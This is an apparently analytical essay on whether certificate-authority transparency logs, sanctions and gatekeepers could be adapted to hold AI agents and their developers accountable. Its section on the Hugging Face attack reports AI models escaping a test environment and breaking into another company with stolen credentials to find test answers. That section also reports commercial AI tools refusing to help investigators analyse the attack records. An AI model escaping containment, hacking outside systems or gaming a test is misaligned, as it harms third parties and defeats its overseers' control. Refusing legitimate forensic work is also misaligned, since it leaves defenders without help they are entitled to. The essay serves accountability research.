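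A CA can't easily replace its name. A new CA has to pass audits and persuade four root programs to include its root, which is still missing from older devices. Entrust and Symantec sold their certificate businesses instead of starting again, and when StartCom prepared to reapply with new roots, readers of Mozilla's mailing list knew who it was. A reputation system for agents could get the same protection only by attaching each agent's record to something about as hard to replace.

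### A false certificate and a disputed order

Certificate logs work partly because a domain owner can easily tell whether he ordered each certificate logged for his domain. Even so, the first of Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 was in the logs for more than 18 months before anyone reported it.

An agent's conduct is much harder to judge than a certificate. Suppose an agent orders 500 chairs when its user wanted 50. The supplier has a valid signed order. Perhaps the agent misread its instructions, the user typed an extra zero, or the supplier's page contained hidden text that misled the agent. To find out, a judge would need the user's messages and the page as the agent saw it, and the user's company and the supplier may want to keep those private. They could put a hash of the conversation in a public log, which would later prove that nobody had altered their copies but wouldn't show who was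 at fault.

The agent being judged can also change. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that current credentials can establish which program is communicating but do not cover the model's trained parameters, its instructions or what it will do next. The same model can respond differently to the same input, run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and change its behaviour between versions. An agent's published description of itself is only a claim by its owner. A website's certificate avoids most of these problems because it certifies only that a key belongs to a domain.

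Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would stop a company from replacing a well-behaved model while keeping the old model's record. But the agent would also have to start again with no history after each update.

A short clean record is weak evidence that an agent is careful. Suppose careful agents go wrong once in 1,000 dealings and careless ones once in 100. After 100 dealings, about 90% of the careful agents still have a clean record, but so do 37% of the careless ones. After 1,000 dealings, 37% of the careful agents and 0.004% of the careless ones do, so a clean record of that length is strong evidence. But an agent whose owner updates it every few weeks might never reach 1,000 dealings under one version.

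Nowak and Sigmund's condition can be extended roughly to cover unreliable records. Let d be the chance that bad conduct leads to a bad entry, and f the chance that good conduct does so because of a mistake or a malicious complaint. Behaving well improves the record only by the difference between the two, so the condition becomes

q(d − f) > c/b.

If half of all partners check the record (q = 0.5), with d at 0.6 and f at 0.1, the left side is 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2. If false complaints raise f to 0.3, the left side falls to 0.15 and good behaviour is no longer worthwhile. Making the log easier to search increases q but does not change d or f. For certificates, f is close to zero because a log entry carries the CA's own signature. For agents, false complaints could be the main difficulty.

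### Who would read a log of conduct

Logs such as the one in ANS record identities but not conduct. Fewer people would have a reason to read a log of conduct than a certificate log. Domain owners have a reason to look for certificates in their own names, and Google checks certificate logs because it makes a browser. A customer whom an agent has cheated knows about his own case but usually has no reason to study the agent's dealings with others. Competitors, insurers and researchers might study those dealings if they could see the details.

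Somebody would also have to decide disputes. Suppose agents make ten million deals a day and one in a thousand leads to a complaint. If each of those 10,000 complaints takes an hour to decide, the system needs 1,250 people working eight-hour days, not counting appeals. AI judges could do much of this more cheaply, but people would have to trust them, and some might be models made by the companies being judged. CA incident reports, by contrast, are few enough for a handful of employees and volunteers to follow.

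Browsers can refuse unlogged certificates because a certificate exists before anyone uses it, whereas an agent's conduct comes after the check. The nearest equivalent would be for both sides of a deal to log a hash of the agreed terms beforehand and the outcome afterwards. The first entry would show that a deal had been made, so a missing outcome would be visible, unlike a certificate missing from a log. Other companies would refuse to deal with an agent that had no such entries, or too many deals without an agreed outcome.

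The arrangement would need secure timestamps, rules for disputed outcomes and some protection for business secrets. Two parties who trusted each other could still deal without logging anything, and colluding companies could log good outcomes for deals that never happened. No business would want to be the first to refuse unlogged agents, because its customers could go to a less demanding rival. Chrome had enough users to require logging on its own, but among millions of ordinary businesses the rule would probably have to come from a marketplace or payment company that could apply it to all its customers at once.

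### Punishing a member that others need

Detection deters nobody unless a sanction is likely to follow. A company that weighs its chances should behave well if

detection chance × sanction chance × loss > gain.

Take an illustrative company that gains 1 from misconduct and loses 20 if others exclude it. The log exposes misconduct 90% of the time, but the company is so important that others exclude it in only 5% of the cases they detect. The expected loss is

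0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9,

which is less than the gain, so misconduct pays. If the sanction chance rises to 0.5, the expected loss is

0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9,

and misconduct is a poor bet. With these numbers, the sanction chance has to be above about 5.6%. Perfect detection would not help a system stuck at 5%, since 1 × 0.05 × 20 is 1, no more than the gain. Once detection is good, a designer of such a system should probably spend less effort on the log and more on making exclusion believable.

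Exclusion became believable in Symantec's case because its customers could move in stages to other CAs with nearly identical products. A phased removal may be gentler on the offender too, as the sale of Symantec's business suggests. This matters less than one might expect. If phasing halves the loss to 10 but raises the sanction chance from 0.05 to 0.5, the expected loss is

0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5,

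five times what it was when the sanction was harsh but unlikely.

Phasing out an AI developer is harder than phasing out a CA. A site owner who changes CAs gets a certificate that does the same job, but a company that changes models has to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests because the new model responds differently. The company could prepare by keeping a second supplier's model ready, much as automatic renewal lets a website switch CAs. With short-lived credentials, a gatekeeper could stop new agents first and let existing agents' credentials expire, but the agents' owners would still need replacements. If only a few developers can do the work, excluding one also makes the others more powerful.

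The calculation assumes that somebody chose the misconduct after considering the odds. Symantec and eMudhra look more careless than calculating. A careless company saves money and time by skipping precautions, and the threat of exclusion deters it only if managers think about that threat when they set the budget. They may not if the business at risk is small, as eMudhra's website certificate business was.

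### The agent or the company that vouches for it

A certificate belongs to one website, but the CA that signed it vouches for many. If an AI agent corresponds to the website, whoever vouches for the agent corresponds to the CA. That could be the model's developer, the company that gives the agent its instructions, or a separate registry.

There are good reasons to attach the main record to a company. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent has no legal personhood, and its identity derives from a person or organisation. By the figures they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys, so in many firms nobody could tell which agent took a given action. When one agent passes work to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets everyone in the chain trace the authority back to a person.

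Excluding individual agents also achieves little if the fault is in a model that thousands of them share, and the owner can start a copy with the same fault under a new name. Root programs similarly concluded that DigiNotar's individual false certificates mattered less than the company's inability to say which certificates it had issued.

But a developer isn't always to blame. If a customer instructs a well-made model to commit fraud, punishing the model's developer resembles punishing a CA because a fraudster obtained a valid certificate for a look-alike domain. Root programs judge a CA only on the checks it promises to make. A fair system would hold each company responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for how the model behaves and how well the developer contains it during its own tests, and the company using the model would answer for the instructions, tools and permissions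 it supplies.

A CA is an imperfect analogy for an AI developer because it has no influence on what a website does after it gets its certificate. A developer shapes everything its model does, so its role is closer to a manufacturer's. This is an argument for holding developers to a higher standard than CAs, but it also makes fault harder to establish, because training can affect behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

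### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual restrictions relaxed. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it is fairly easy to decide whom to hold responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that calling such agents "rogue" distracts from the company's decisions about the test and may help its legal defence.

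Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it several days before OpenAI identified itself as the source. Until then, the public knew only that an outside AI agent was involved. A false certificate carries the signature of the CA that issued it, but an attacking agent has no reason to sign its requests. Systems such as Web Bot Auth can't identify an agent that doesn't sign its requests or that uses stolen credentials, as these models did.

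A registry of agents would probably not have helped either. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model, never meant for release, accounted for most of the activity. Companies would have little reason to list such a model in a registry for agents that deal with the public, and no customer would have looked it up.

OpenAI had the fullest record. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Similarly, DigiNotar's server held evidence of the attack in Iran for weeks, but nobody at the company examined it. An outside reader with access to OpenAI's test records might have raised the alarm, but only if they understood the signs and had someone to tell.

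After the incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent assessment (OpenAI, 2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. In the certificate system, by contrast, Andrew Ayer could search for Symantec's test certificates in any period without asking Symantec.

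Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete traces of what the models did. He also asked for computing power worth $100 million so that researchers could build defences. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. Jacobs adds that commercial AI tools had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead used an open model on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 actions. Anyone who wants to read a log of agents' conduct will need tools that don't refuse to analyse records of misconduct.

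Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have had both a root program's authority to exclude it and a plan for moving its customers elsewhere, as browser makers had by the end of the Symantec case. Hugging Face could block OpenAI's accounts and known addresses, but that would protect only Hugging Face. Cloud companies could in principle stop running OpenAI's models, and payment companies could stop collecting its subscriptions, but either step would mainly hurt the many people and businesses that relied on its products and had nothing to do with the test. A sudden cut-off would also remove services that depended on those models, perhaps including some that other companies used for security.

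Exclusion would also have worked less directly against OpenAI than it does against a CA. Distrusting a CA punishes the company and makes its false certificates useless. OpenAI's models didn't need Hugging Face to accept a credential from OpenAI. Even if every customer had left, OpenAI could still have run the same test on its own computers or rented ones for as long as it had the money. A reputation system can make a developer more careful, but it can't stop the developer's agents from breaking into other systems.

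In practice the pressure came from courts and governments. *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face* (Sunil, 2026) reports a lawsuit by LASST, an AI safety group. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. These bodies can demand documents that a business partner would never see, but they are slow, and most were still investigating more than three months after the attack.

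A milder sanction might have been available sooner. Google responded to Symantec's first failure, in 2015, by demanding that it log its certificates, not by excluding it. A cloud company or large customer could similarly keep dealing with a developer on condition that an independent body receives continuous records of its high-risk tests. This condition would do almost no harm to innocent customers, which makes the threat to impose it believable. The records would also provide evidence for a harsher decision later.

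### Who could do the browser's job

Root programs can reach nearly every website visitor and can act within hours, without an order from anyone. Each candidate for a similar role with agents has only part of this power. None of them has the role yet, so the comparison below is an inference from how these businesses and institutions generally work.

| Candidate | Reach | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Appeal |
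|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Agents on their own machines; a large developer may have others | Hours | Some sell competing agents or have invested in developers | Contract terms, then courts |
| Network operators | Traffic to the sites they protect | Minutes, if they can recognise the agent | They may sell tools for controlling agents | Site owners may override a block; agent owners have little recourse |
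| Payment companies | Agents that buy or sell | Hours for a block, longer for a disputed payment | They earn fees from the agents they would exclude | Set procedures for payments, weaker ones for excluded businesses |
| App stores and marketplaces | Agents that need their users or listings | Hours | They may sell rival products | Internal review, then courts |
| Agent registries | Only people and software that check the registry | Minutes | Registered companies may pay their costs | Depends on the registry's rules |
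| States | Developers and users within their territory, including internal tests | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | They may favour national companies or need an agent themselves | Courts, where these are independent |

Payment companies seem best placed to deal with ordinary commercial fraud. They already handle disputes, can cut off a fraudster's income, and see both sides of a sale. They would have been of little use against the attack on Hugging Face, because it involved no purchases.

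Cloud companies are better placed to stop an attack in progress if it runs on their machines and they can identify it, but they have serious conflicts of interest. Microsoft, for instance, has invested heavily in OpenAI, so people would doubt its decision if it spared OpenAI or punished a rival. Google has a comparable conflict over certificates, but other root programs see the same public evidence, whereas cloud companies can't normally see what runs on each other's machines.

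Like the CA/Browser Forum's rules, a registry's list of banned agents would matter only if others, such as cloud companies, payment companies or websites, enforced it. Whoever ran the registry would still have influence, because busy companies tend to copy lists, as makers of Linux systems copy Mozilla's.

Of the candidates, only states can inspect an internal test before anything leaves the company. They can also order a company to stop without first persuading its customers to leave. But a state may be reluctant to stop a company that its army or economy depends on, and a developer can sometimes move work to another country. For the most dangerous tests, a state's slow legal procedure might still be better than a fast private one with no access to the test.

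### One gatekeeper or several

The main argument for a single gatekeeper is that it gives everyone the same answer. Companies would not have to interpret disputed records themselves, and an agent excluded in one place could not simply move to another. Zhu and colleagues' theory adds some support, because it shows that everyone could still refuse to cooperate even with good public reports. A widely trusted list could help people settle on cooperation by giving each of them reason to expect the others to act on it.

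Several gatekeepers are safer than one when a gatekeeper makes a mistake or protects a friend, but how much safer depends on how their decisions are combined. Suppose there are four gatekeepers, each of which excludes 80% of bad developers and 2% of good ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Bad developers excluded | Good developers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper decides | 80% | 2% |
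| Any one of four can exclude | 99.8% | 7.8% |
| Three of four must agree | 82% | 0.003% |

CAs are already subject to something close to the second rule. This is reasonable because a single bad CA can endanger any website, while site owners can replace a good CA that is wrongly excluded. The balance could be different for AI developers, because wrongly excluding one may harm many more customers. Requiring three gatekeepers to agree on an exclusion would protect good developers much better than relying on a single gatekeeper, and would catch slightly more bad ones.

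The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that gatekeepers err independently. Gatekeepers that read the same misleading log would tend to make the same mistake, and smaller ones might copy the largest. Waiting for agreement also takes time. In the case of eMudhra's one-byte keys, waiting for a third root program would have delayed the final decision by two days, until Apple acted on 19 October.

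One compromise would let any gatekeeper impose a temporary block in an emergency but require several gatekeepers to agree before the block became permanent. The developer could answer the evidence in the meantime. Article 45a of the EU's identity law contains a related idea. For agents, the temporary block would have to expire automatically, because otherwise a gatekeeper that competed with the developer could prolong it by delaying the review.
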